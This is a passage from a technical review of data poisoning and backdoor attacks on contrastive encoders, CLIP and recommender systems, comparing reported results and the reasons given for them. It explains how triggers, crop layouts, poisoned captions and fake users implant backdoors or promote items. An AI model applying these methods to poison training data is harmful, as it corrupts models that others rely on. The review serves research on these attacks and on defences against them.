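Someone whose supervised classifier fails on poisoned data can switch to contrastive learning, so Wang and colleagues looked for noise that makes both methods fail. They noticed that when a supervised network trains with contrastive learning's strong transformations, its contrastive loss also falls, even though training doesn't minimise it directly. An attacker can therefore strengthen the transformations and generate the noise with the supervised loss, which takes less computation. This gives augmented unlearnable examples (AUE) when applied to unlearnable examples, and augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP) when applied to adversarial poisoning. The noise for CIFAR-10 took under three hours to compute on one graphics card, compared with about 48 hours for Contrastive Poisoning.

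| Training images | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.5% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, AUE | 18.9% | 52.4% | 57.0% | 58.2% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10, AAP (targeted) | 9.2% | 39.1% | 40.4% | 43.3% | 42.1% |
| CIFAR-10, AAP (untargeted) | 29.7% | 32.3% | 23.2% | 35.5% | 34.1% |
| ImageNet-100, clean | 77.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 62.2% | 65.8% |
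| ImageNet-100, AUE | 5.1% | 5.2% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet-100, AAP (targeted) | 14.4% | 20.3% | 14.5% | 24.8% | 16.6% |

BYOL and SimSiam failed here too. On CIFAR-10, as Wang and colleagues strengthened AUE's transformations from zero to the final setting, the alignment gap rose from 0.14 to 0.27, the uniformity gap rose from 0.07 to 0.34, and SimCLR's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 52.4%. Varying one attack this way is better evidence than comparing 16 different ones, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two gaps, because they rose together.

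These accuracies aren't directly comparable with the original Contrastive Poisoning results, because Wang and colleagues also trained the linear probe on poisoned images. They argue that someone who collects protected data has no clean copies. When they trained the probe on clean images, AUE, AAP and the older adversarial attacks became weaker, while Contrastive Poisoning remained about as strong. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results for adversarial poisoning on SimCLR, 81.5% with a clean probe and 48.4% with a poisoned one. An encoder trained on AUE or AAP images may therefore still hold useful information about clean images that a probe trained on poisoned images doesn't detect.

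### Data made unusable for several tasks

Most of this work now aims to protect data, with the image owner acting as the attacker. An owner can't know what a collector will train, so the noise should spoil the images for every task. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, found that existing methods fall well short of this. They trained one model on scene classification, keypoints, depth and segmentation using Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes labeled for many tasks. Noise that ruins an ordinary classifier had little effect on this model. They suggest that the noise relies on simple features tied to class labels, and that shortcuts for different tasks conflict.

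Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *MTL-UE*, studied the same problem with face photographs that carry 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person is smiling. As they increased the number of labels to protect, most existing methods first became more effective and then less so. With all 40 labels, these methods failed almost completely against models trained on a single label. When a method optimises each image's noise separately, images with the same label end up with inconsistent noise, which makes a poor shortcut. MTL-UE instead trains a generator that combines learned patterns, one for each label value. It can also protect some labels while leaving others usable.

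Both approaches require the tasks to be known in advance. In *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a noise generator on some tasks while repeatedly checking it on others, so that its noise would generalise. They trained it on segmentation, object detection and human pose, then applied it to Taskonomy. Scene recognition, which was not one of the training tasks, fell from 71.0% to 33.0%, whereas the best earlier method reduced it only to 61.9%. The average error in keypoint detection rose from 3.1 to 22.5. *MUGEN* (2026) extends the idea to graphs, with a single released dataset meant to resist learning about nodes, links and whole graphs.

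The three image studies trained their victim models on labelled tasks, so they provide no evidence about false negatives. They show that noise can be very effective on one task and nearly useless on another. Contrastive Poisoning has an advantage here because it damages the encoder, but its tests on other datasets covered only image classification.

### Who could carry out such an attack

Altering every image is a strong requirement. He and colleagues tested smaller shares on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and per-image noise, and compared the result with simply leaving the poisoned images out:

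| Share poisoned | Training on all images | Training on the clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.9% | – |
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| 5% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

When 80% or more of the images were poisoned, the encoder performed worse than it would have without the poisoned ones. At 20% or less, they made almost no difference. AUE weakens even faster as the share of clean images grows. With 5% of the images left clean, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 69.7%, and with 20% left clean it reached 79.7%.

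A saboteur who controls 0.1% of a web crawl wants to damage what the encoder learns from everyone else's images, and nothing in the table suggests that this noise could do so. A data owner may only want to make their own images useless to the collector. At a 20% share, adding the poisoned images raised accuracy by just 0.2 points, so the collector gained almost nothing from them. He and colleagues have in mind owners of this kind who can alter most or all of the data before release, such as a hospital that shares X-rays or a weather service that shares satellite pictures.

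Supervised results are less uniform. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), training on a clean half of the data gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding unlearnable examples reduced it to 69.68%. Poisoned images can thus lower accuracy despite the clean ones, even when they make up a smaller share of the data than in the SimCLR tests. That share is still far larger than an outsider could plant in a web crawl.

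Poisoning can fail to protect owners' images when collectors start from an existing model. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.1% with clean images and 82.7% with TUE, one of the attacks that had worked against SimCLR. Their own method, BAIT, which ties the noise to wrong labels, reduced accuracy to 14.4%.

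Freezing part of the existing model also weakens the noise's effect. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a network trained from scratch on images with one kind of noise reached only 13.9% accuracy, but a network with its first two pretrained blocks frozen reached 79.3%. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that unlearnable examples became much less effective when the victim kept a trusted encoder fixed and trained only a linear classifier. All three studies trained with labels, so they don't show whether an existing encoder would also resist Contrastive Poisoning if its contrastive training continued on poisoned images.

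## Experiments that insert a small number of poisoned images

Contrastive Poisoning did almost no damage when it poisoned a fifth of the training images or less. Backdoors and targeted attacks succeed with far fewer poisoned images, usually 1% of the training set or less. They only try to move one photograph, or the images that carry one trigger, into the wrong region of the sphere. Nearly all of these attacks do this by creating false positives.

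### Attacks through captions

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP training. To make the model classify one particular photograph as a basketball, they searched the training data for captions containing the word "basketball", paired each caption with a copy of the photograph and added these pairs to the training set. For a backdoor, they used many different photographs, each with a small checkerboard patch. Every planted pair is a false positive, so the loss pulls the picture towards a caption that doesn't describe it.

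Training could also lower the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the picture's, which wouldn't help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis therefore used varied captions, so that moving the picture's embedding would be simpler than moving every caption's.

The experiments used Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. With three poisoned image-caption pairs in the set, the model gave the target photograph the attacker's chosen label, out of 1,000 possible labels, in 40% of trials. A backdoor attack succeeded 50% of the time with 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the set. These figures are for zero-shot classification, in which the model compares an image with several descriptions, such as "a photo of a basketball", and picks the closest. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on clean images.

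Carlini and Terzis also planted 300 images in training sets ranging from 50,000 to 3 million examples, and the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. In their batches of 1,024 pairs, a clean image has on average about six poisoned captions among its negatives with the smallest set, but only about 0.1 with the largest. The encoder trains on each planted positive pair once per pass through the data, whatever the size of the set. The attack therefore seems to depend on the planted positive pairs and not on how often their captions serve as negatives for clean images. With only 75 planted images, however, the backdoor weakened once the training set grew beyond a million examples.

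In a backdoored model, two unrelated images that both carried the patch had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 without it. CLIP's loss compares images only with captions, so unlike SimCLR's, it never directly pushes two images with the patch apart. This may be one reason the attack needs a much lower poisoning rate than attacks on image-only training. Another may be that the attacker writes the caption and so chooses the poisoned image's positive.

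### Attacks through crops

Without captions, the attacker has to get both halves of a false positive pair from one image. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues introduced SSL-Backdoor in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. It pastes a coloured patch at a random position on images of the target class, such as Rottweilers. The attack works when one random crop contains the patch and the other shows only the dog.

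To check whether the attack depends on matching two views, Saha and colleagues also tried it on two older methods that don't match views. Jigsaw trains a network to work out the order of shuffled image pieces, and RotNet trains one to recognise how far an image has been rotated. In five experiments on ImageNet-100, they patched all of the roughly 1,300 images in one class, about 1% of the data. They then patched the 4,950 test images from the other classes and counted how many a linear classifier put in the target class.

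| Training method | Matches two views | Uses negatives | Patched images put in the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Yes | Yes | 2,383 (48%) |
| BYOL | Yes | No | 3,292 (67%) |
| Jigsaw | No | No | 29 (0.6%) |
| RotNet | No | No | 35 (0.7%) |

The table uses all five experiments, but the paper's averages for the last three methods (2,463, 31 and 49) leave out two of them. BYOL, which uses no negatives, was more vulnerable than MoCo v2 in four of the five, so the attack doesn't need negatives. The attack seems to need matched views, although Jigsaw and RotNet, which don't match views, also learned weaker features, with clean accuracies of about 45% and 48%.

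*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) made the false positive more explicit by joining the photograph the attacker wants misclassified to a photograph from the desired class, either side by side or one above the other. If the two random crops land on different halves, the encoder learns to represent the two photographs alike.

They added 500 joined images to CIFAR-10, trained SimCLR on the combined data and then trained a classifier on STL-10. In eight of ten trials, the classifier gave the target photograph the chosen label. The average cosine similarity between the target and photographs of the chosen class was 0.69, compared with 0.18 without the attack. When the victim trained without random cropping, only one attack in ten succeeded. In a backdoor version, where one half of each joined image carried a trigger, the classifier assigned 96.5% of triggered images to the chosen class.

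Increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 images raised the number of negatives per anchor from 510 to 2,046, but the success rate stayed at 80%. Ten trials per setting are enough to detect only a large effect.

CTRL, an attack by Li and colleagues, adds a periodic pattern that covers the whole image, so it doesn't depend on where the crops fall. They compared it with SSL-Backdoor, which uses a patch. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the patch attack succeeded 33.2% of the time when the patch was placed at random positions, but only 10.5% of the time, about chance, when it was fixed in the lower-right corner.

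Li and colleagues report in their abstract that the CTRL attack succeeds at least 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 with at most 1% of the images poisoned. That result requires a test-time trigger five times as strong as the one in the training images. In the main experiments, the test-time trigger was twice as strong, and the attack succeeded 85.3% of the time. An attacker can use a stronger trigger at test time because that trigger doesn't have to go unnoticed in the training data.

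### Choosing the layout

Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, worked out how to arrange an image so that its crops form a false positive pair as often as possible. Their attack, CorruptEncoder, cuts an object of the target class out of its photograph and pastes it onto an unrelated background along with the trigger. For square crops of side $s$, the probability of a useful pair is

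$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_{0}^{S} p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Here $p_1(s)$ is the probability that one crop lies entirely inside the object, $p_2(s)$ is the probability that the other crop contains the whole trigger and no part of the object, and $S$ is the largest crop size. They proved that the object should sit in a corner and the trigger in the middle of the remaining area. They found by numerical search that the background should be about twice as wide as the object, or twice as tall if the trigger is above or below the object.

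Useful pairs are rare even with this layout. For a square object and a trigger one fifth as wide, the formula gives a probability of about 2.2%, or 4.5% if either crop can be the one with the trigger. With 650 poisoned images, each pass through the data would produce about 29 useful pairs.

Zhang and colleagues used three photographs of the target class to make 650 poisoned images, about 0.5% of an ImageNet-100 training set. With MoCo v2, 96.2% of triggered images were classified as the target class. The rate was 89.9% when the later task used 100 different ImageNet classes. They report that the attack also works with SwAV, which uses no negatives.

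In another test, they made the victim take its second crop from close to the first, so the two crops rarely separated the object from the trigger. This reduced the success rate from 89.9% to 0.9%, even though MoCo's negatives were still in the loss. When they kept random cropping but removed all other random image changes, the success rate was still 69.3%. These results strongly suggest that the attack works through the positive pair, although cropping also alters the training in other ways.

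### Noisy Alignment

Even with better cropping, SSL-Backdoor can fail because the trigger appears only on images of the target class during training. At test time the attacker puts it on other images, such as a panda, whose own features may outweigh the trigger. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, addressed this by also putting the trigger on unrelated images during training. For example, they place a panda image with the trigger next to an image of the target class. When one crop falls on each image, training pulls the triggered panda towards the target class, so the encoder learns to ignore the panda when the trigger is present.

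They explained the effect by splitting the vector of the triggered image, $v$, into a part along the unit vector $u$ of a target-class image and a part at right angles to it:

$$v = (v^{\top}u)\,u + v_{\perp}, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{v^{\top}u}{\sqrt{(v^{\top}u)^2 + \lVert v_{\perp}\rVert^2}}$$

Raising the cosine makes the first part larger and shrinks $v_{\perp}$, which contains what remains of the panda. A well-aligned pair therefore also suppresses the original content.

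Chen and colleagues then removed the chance involved in cropping by giving the training code a triggered image and a target-class image directly as the two views of a positive pair. Real attackers cannot do this, but it isolates the effect of a guaranteed false positive. On ImageNet-100, the success rate was 97.7% for SimCLR and 97.3% for MoCo v2, which use negatives, and 98.5% for BYOL and 96.1% for SimSiam, which don't. When the attack relied on random crops, success ranged from 64.8% to 97.1%. The false positive alone is therefore enough to create a nearly perfect backdoor, and the use of negatives made little difference.

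Chen and colleagues used the same idea against CLIP, putting the trigger on 250 of 50,000 captioned images and giving those images captions that named the target class. The attack succeeded 87.1% of the time when the images showed the target class, and every time when they were unrelated to it. This is probably because a truthful caption already fits the picture, so the encoder relies less on the trigger. The 250 images are 0.5% of the set, although the paper gives the figure as 0.05%.

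### Reported results

The table gives each paper's main result. The accuracy in brackets is for an encoder trained without poison, where the source gives one.

| Attack | Training data and method | Images poisoned | Success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, one target photograph | Conceptual Captions, CLIP | 3 (0.0001%) | 40% | No significant drop |
| Captions, backdoor | Conceptual Captions, CLIP | 300 (0.01%) | 50% | No significant drop |
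| SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 1,300 (1%) | 48% | 67.8% (68.0%) |
| PoisonedEncoder, one target photograph | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 500 (1%) | 80% | 71.5% (71.8%) |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 500 (1%) | 85.3% | 80.5% |
| CorruptEncoder | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 650 (0.5%) | 96.2% | 69.6% (69.3%) |
| Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 650 (0.5%) | 84.8% | 68.3% |
| Noisy Alignment | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 2,500 (5%) | 85.6% | 68.3% |

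Chen and colleagues state a poisoning rate of 0.5% for both datasets, but 2,500 poisoned images are 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000. Their CIFAR-10 attack therefore used five times as much poison as the other CIFAR-10 attacks in the table.

### Do negatives help or hinder the attacker?

Chen and colleagues ran several attacks on the same four training methods, so the attacks can be compared within one laboratory. The table shows the attacks' success rates, including those for an improved version of CorruptEncoder and a version of CTRL in which the victim doesn't blur its training images.

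| Attack | SimCLR (negatives) | MoCo v2 (negatives) | BYOL (none) | SimSiam (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100 | 33.9% | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% |
| SSL-Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 69.2% | 67.6% | 40.1% | 69.1% |
| CorruptEncoder, ImageNet-100 | 42.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% |
| CTRL without blurring, CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 40.1% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Noisy Alignment, ImageNet-100 | 64.8% | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% |
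| Noisy Alignment, CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 75.9% | 72.6% | 79.9% |

The two methods with negatives were more vulnerable on average in three rows and less vulnerable in the other three. Li and colleagues' results for CTRL on CIFAR-100 are also mixed: 68.8% with SimCLR, 42.3% with BYOL and 83.9% with SimSiam. If false negatives were the main reason these backdoors worked, BYOL and SimSiam should have resisted them much better.

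The choice of which images to poison also fits poorly with a false-negative explanation. SSL-Backdoor and CTRL alter images that already belong to the target class, which adds no false negatives, and the existing repulsion between images in that class hinders the attack.

Saha and colleagues also pasted the same patch on 5% of the training images, chosen at random from all classes. The shared patch should make these images harder negatives for one another, but accuracy on clean images fell only from 50.3% to 49.4%. This is weak evidence about false negatives, because the patched images mostly came from different classes. A more direct experiment would use planted images only as negatives, which MoCo's queue would allow. None of these papers includes such an experiment.

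Sun and colleagues' bi-level trigger method, known as BLTO, is the attack most closely tied to the negative term, because they designed it to withstand the scattering of triggered images. The attacker alternates between two steps:

1. Train a simulated encoder on the clean data plus triggered images of the target class, using the ordinary contrastive loss.
2. Freeze that encoder and adjust the network that generates the triggers so that any triggered image lands close to the target class.

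With $g_\psi$ as the trigger generator, $f_\theta$ as the frozen encoder and $t_1, t_2$ as random image changes, the second step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[S\left(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\ f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\right)\right]$$

where $S$ is a similarity measure, $x$ is any training image and $x_r$ is an image of the target class. If the negatives scatter the triggered images in the first step, the generator has to find triggers that keep them together anyway.

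However, the second step also rewards changes that make an image look like the target class to an encoder with no backdoor. When Chen and colleagues passed CIFAR-10 images with BLTO's triggers through clean encoders, 80% to 90% were still classified as the target class. Poisoning added only 9 to 18 percentage points, although it could not have added much more. Most of BLTO's success on CIFAR-10 in these tests therefore came from altering the test image, as in an adversarial example.

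BLTO is weaker evidence about negatives because its triggers work even when the training data isn't poisoned, so its high success rate doesn't show that it overcame the scattering. On ImageNet-100, poisoning raised the success rate by 33.8 points with SimCLR, 34.0 with MoCo v2, 47.1 with BYOL and 23.1 with SimSiam. If scattering were the main obstacle, BYOL and SimSiam, which don't use negatives, should both have been easier to poison, but SimSiam was the hardest.

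### The 2026 re-evaluation

Dai, Gao and colleagues reran six of these attacks under the same conditions in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (May 2026). On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 1% of the images, made "truck" the target class and trained SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam for 600 epochs. Clean accuracy was between 75% and 85%. They then took the four attacks that had some effect and tested them on ImageNet-100. The ranges cover the four training methods.

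| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 13% to 39% | Near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | About 10% (chance) | Not tested |
| CTRL | About 10% to 98% | Near chance |
| BLTO | 91% to 93% | About 10 points lower |
| CorruptEncoder | About 10% (chance) | Not tested |
| Noisy Alignment | 88% to nearly 100% | 85% to nearly 100% |

Only BLTO and Noisy Alignment worked reliably. Noisy Alignment is the clearest case of a successful backdoor, because BLTO's figures include any effect its triggers would have had on clean encoders.

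CTRL succeeded 97.9% of the time with SimCLR and 93.2% with SimSiam, but failed completely with MoCo v2. SimCLR and MoCo v2 both use InfoNCE and negatives, so the presence of negatives can't explain the difference between them. Blurring may be part of the reason. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, leaving out blurring raised CTRL's success from 11.2% to 40.1% with MoCo v2, and from 22.0% to 81.1% with SimCLR. Li and colleagues didn't use blurring in their original experiments.

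Dai and colleagues attribute the failure of PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder to the many clean trucks in the training data, because they think both attacks depend on the target class being absent from it. The original results don't support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues reached a success rate of 96.2% with a target class that was in the training data. The backdoor version of PoisonedEncoder reached 96.5% with airplanes as the target, and CIFAR-10 contains thousands of airplane images. The failures may instead come from something else in the setup, such as how the poisoned images fit into CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 pixels.

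Results for the same attack vary widely between laboratories. Using MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 with about 650 patched images, Saha and colleagues found that SSL-Backdoor caused about 12% of triggered images to be classified as the target class. Zhang and colleagues measured 5.5%, and Chen and colleagues measured 50.9%. The studies used different target classes, patches and training settings. A single success rate is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an attack would be elsewhere, and small differences between training methods are weak evidence about the role of negatives.

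Dai and colleagues also observed that triggered images clustered together regardless of what they showed, even when few of them ended up in the target class. They propose using this clustering as a watermark. A dataset's owner would plant triggered images in it and later check whether a suspect model places images with that trigger unusually close together. SimCLR and MoCo v2 do push triggered images apart, as the scattering argument says, but evidently not strongly enough to undo the clustering that the trigger causes.

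### An attack on contrastive clustering

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, October 2026) extended backdoors to models that sort images into groups without labels. Such a model learns to give two views of an image similar embeddings and to assign them to the same cluster. A trigger that appears in both views helps with both tasks, so the model learns to treat it as a meaningful feature of the images in that cluster.

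After training, the attacker adds a trigger associated with one cluster to an image that belongs in another, so that the model puts the image in the wrong cluster. That cluster is the model's final output, whereas the attacks on encoders described above produce a wrong label only after someone trains a classifier or supplies descriptions of the classes.

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on STL-10 and two subsets of ImageNet, one containing only dogs. The attack seriously disrupted the clustering of triggered images but largely preserved the results on clean images, although its strength varied by dataset. Their explanation again relies on matched views, not false negatives.

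### Evidence from deployed encoders

None of these papers documents a poisoned contrastive encoder outside the laboratory. The researchers trained the affected models themselves or, in a few cases, fine-tuned public ones. Chen and colleagues, for example, took the released CLIP and SigLIP image-text models, which were not poisoned, and continued training them on poisoned pairs, reaching success rates of 100% and 99%.

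In 2021, Carlini and Terzis wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody was using image-text classifiers of this kind where security was critical. They added that their attack could not harm any system that existed then. That assessment is now five years old, and none of the papers reports searching publicly used encoders for planted triggers.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. A backdoored encoder performs normally on clean images, so ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the backdoor. Someone who doesn't know the trigger would need a method for detecting poisoned images or models.

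It is also unclear how many images an attacker would need to poison a large commercial model. CLIP's training set had 400 million pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.5% would mean planting 2 million images, and even 0.01% would mean 40,000. The number could be much lower if the count of planted pairs matters more than their share of the dataset, as Carlini and Terzis's tests suggest. They also found that larger models were easier to backdoor, at least between 1 million and 30 million parameters. But their largest dataset had 15 million images, and they used it to test only attacks on single photographs. Those attacks succeeded 20% of the time with 15 planted pairs.

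## Evidence from recommender systems and text retrieval

Most poisoning attacks on image encoders work through positive pairs, but two studies outside computer vision link poisoning more closely to negatives. In recommender systems, repulsion between negatives may make an unpopular product easier to promote. In text search, the choice of negatives strongly affects whether a backdoor works.

### How even spreading could help an unpopular item

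A recommender gives every user and every item a vector, and recommends the items whose vectors have the largest dot products with the user's. It usually learns by comparing an item $i$ that user $u$ has chosen with an item $j$ that the user has not:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(z_u^{\top}z_i - z_u^{\top}z_j\right)\right]$$

Here $z$ is a vector, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Training pulls the user towards $i$ and away from $j$. Users gather around popular items because these often appear as $i$, while training pushes unpopular items away from users because they appear mostly as $j$.

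Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, studied recommenders that add InfoNCE to this loss with a weight of 0.1. A positive pair is two altered versions of the same user or item, and the negatives are other users and items. InfoNCE spreads the vectors more evenly, which is the uniformity effect described earlier. In their plots, users and popular items formed a tight cluster with unpopular items far outside it, but the three groups mixed when InfoNCE was added. An unpopular item then has more users nearby, so an attacker may need less effort to get it onto those users' recommendation lists.

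Spreading users evenly could also hinder an attacker. Moving an item into a tight cluster of users brings it close to many of them at once, but when users are spread out, it can be close to only some of them. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

### The link to singular values

Wang and colleagues measured the spread by computing the singular values of a matrix containing all the vectors. Each singular value measures how much of the data lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. A few large values followed by a steep drop mean that most vectors lie along a few directions. The values fell steeply for LightGCN, a widely used recommender that computes each user's vector from the items they chose and each item's vector from the users who chose it. They fell more gently for four recommenders that add a contrastive loss to LightGCN.

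The paper also offers a theoretical reason, an upper bound on the contrastive loss. Per user or item, the bound is

$$\frac{L_{\text{cl}}}{N} < \log N + a_{\max} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of users and items, $a_i$ is the product of the $i$-th singular values of the two altered versions of the data, and $a_{\max}$ is the largest of these products. The bound falls when the largest singular value shrinks, so a smaller bound goes with a smoother set of singular values. The proof sets the temperature to 1 and assumes that the two versions nearly match and have the same singular vectors.

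This bound is too loose to explain what training does. DouBan, a set of Chinese film ratings, has 39,652 users and items, and the vectors had 64 dimensions. With nearly matching versions, the bound is at least 629 per user or item, while the loss can never exceed 12.6, so lowering the bound need not lower the loss. The measured singular values are better evidence, but smooth singular values alone don't guarantee an even spread. Vectors packed into 64 equally large, tight clusters at right angles to one another have equal singular values, just as vectors spread evenly over a sphere do.

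### The CLeaR attack

Wang and colleagues designed an attack called CLeaR, in which the attacker registers fake users and chooses the items they interact with. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train the recommender on the real users and the current fake users.
2. Adjust the fake users' interactions to spread the vectors more widely (dispersion) and to raise the target items' scores (rank).

For dispersion, the attack estimates the direction along which the vectors vary most and favours interactions that shrink their extent along it. For rank, it compares each target item $t$ with $m_u$, the score of the last item on user $u$'s recommendation list, and maximises

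$$\sum_u \sum_t g\left(z_u^{\top}z_t - m_u\right)$$

The function $g$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number $x$ into $e^x - 1$, so its slope below zero is $e^x$. When the target scores 3 below the last item on a user's list, the slope is only 0.05, so the attack concentrates on users whose lists the target has nearly reached.

The tests used ten unpopular target items per dataset. There were 1% as many fake users as real ones, and none had more interactions than the average real user. The main measure was the hit ratio, the share of users whose top 50 recommendations include a target. The table also covers a simple random attack, in which fake users interact with the targets and with random items. The ranges cover the four contrastive recommenders: SSL4Rec, SGL, SimGCL and XSimGCL.

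| Dataset | LightGCN, random attack | Contrastive, random attack | LightGCN, CLeaR | Contrastive, CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | 0.10% | 0.19–0.59% | 0.23% | 1.00–1.81% |
| Epinions | 0.42% | 0.82–1.61% | 0.95% | 3.42–5.56% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.20% | 0.21–0.40% | 0.24% | 0.46–0.84% |
| Yelp | 0.0019% | 0.0020–0.0156% | 0.0026% | 0.0037–0.0256% |

The contrastive recommenders were more vulnerable than LightGCN in every comparison in the table, with hit ratios under CLeaR between 1.4 and 9.8 times as high. The absolute effects were sometimes tiny. On Yelp, which has 31,668 users, the highest hit ratio corresponds to about eight people. Wang and colleagues also ran seven other attacks, including several that train a model to design the fake users. CLeaR had the highest hit ratio in 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and recommender, though sometimes by a small margin. When the researchers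 raised the share of fake users from 1% to 5%, hit ratios rose for the contrastive recommenders but changed little for LightGCN.

To separate the two objectives, they ran each one alone:

| Dataset and recommender | Random attack | Dispersion only | Rank only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan, SSL4Rec | 0.19% | 0.57% | 1.36% | 1.81% |
| DouBan, XSimGCL | 0.59% | 0.35% | 0.64% | 1.00% |
| Epinions, SSL4Rec | 0.82% | 1.58% | 3.59% | 5.56% |
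| Epinions, SGL | 1.51% | 1.68% | 2.19% | 4.15% |

Adding dispersion to the rank objective helped in all eight combinations tested, but dispersion alone outperformed the random attack in only five. Even the dispersion-only attack doesn't isolate the effect of dispersion, because the fake users always interact with the target items, which promotes those items directly through the ordinary recommendation loss. On DouBan, 1% of users is 28 accounts, so each target gains about 28 interactions, while the average item has only 22.

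The study also doesn't isolate the effect of false negatives. In Wang and colleagues' loss, a user's negatives include all items, even those the user has chosen. A user and a chosen item are a clear false negative pair, because the recommendation loss pulls them together while InfoNCE pushes them apart. Removing only these pairs from the negatives would show how much they contribute to the vulnerability, but the experiments compare recommenders with and without the whole contrastive loss. The proposed cause of the vulnerability is the repulsion between all pairs, which exists before the attacker adds anything.

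### Retests of the recommender result

In *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, a follow-up by largely the same team, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-attack comparison and again found that the contrastive recommenders promoted the targets more than LightGCN did. But CLeaR's results changed a great deal. With SSL4Rec on DouBan, its hit ratio fell to 0.18%, a tenth of the earlier figure, while the random attack reached 0.15%, so CLeaR's lead shrank from more than ninefold to about 15%. The newer experiments used longer vectors and a deeper network, which may account for some of the change.

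A separate group, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), found no consistent difference between recommenders with and without a contrastive loss. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, they ran CLeaR and other attacks, again with 1% fake users. The table gives the share of users who had at least one of five target items in their top 20, before and after the attack.

| Dataset | LightGCN | SGL (contrastive) | SimGCL (contrastive) |
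|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 4.17% → 4.84% | 1.71% → 1.98% | 1.52% → 2.17% |
| Gowalla | 0.99% → 1.74% | 0.97% → 1.72% | 1.10% → 1.38% |
| Amazon-book | 0.158% → 0.181% | 0.209% → 0.219% | 0.162% → 0.211% |

In percentage points, a contrastive recommender rose more than LightGCN in only one of the six comparisons, SimGCL on Amazon-book. In relative terms, SimGCL also rose more on MovieLens-1M, by 43% compared with 16% for LightGCN. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

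The set-ups differ in two important ways. Xie and colleagues drew their targets from all items, popular or not, and they used a simpler substitute recommender to compute the fake users, because a real attacker seldom knows the victim's model. The substitute alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on DouBan with a separately trained LightGCN as the substitute, and measured 0.82% to 1.71% for the contrastive recommenders and 0.21% for LightGCN. The random attack doesn't need a substitute, and in the newer tests it had almost no effect on either kind of recommender.

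The choice of targets doesn't fully explain it either. When Xie and colleagues attacked only unpopular items on MovieLens-1M, the hit ratio rose by 0.30 points with LightGCN and 0.32 with SGL. When they attacked popular items, it rose by 2.3 and 3.8 points. According to the dispersion argument, a contrastive loss should especially help unpopular items, but SGL was more vulnerable than LightGCN mainly when the targets were popular. The claim that contrastive recommenders are easier to poison therefore rests mainly on one team's experiments.

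### Hard negatives in text search

A dense retriever, the kind of search engine in the second study, turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. It trains with InfoNCE on labelled pairs of a query and a passage that answers it. The simplest negatives are the other queries' passages in the same batch. Many systems add hard negatives, which share words with the query but don't contain the answer. They often find them with BM25, an older formula that scores passages by matching words.

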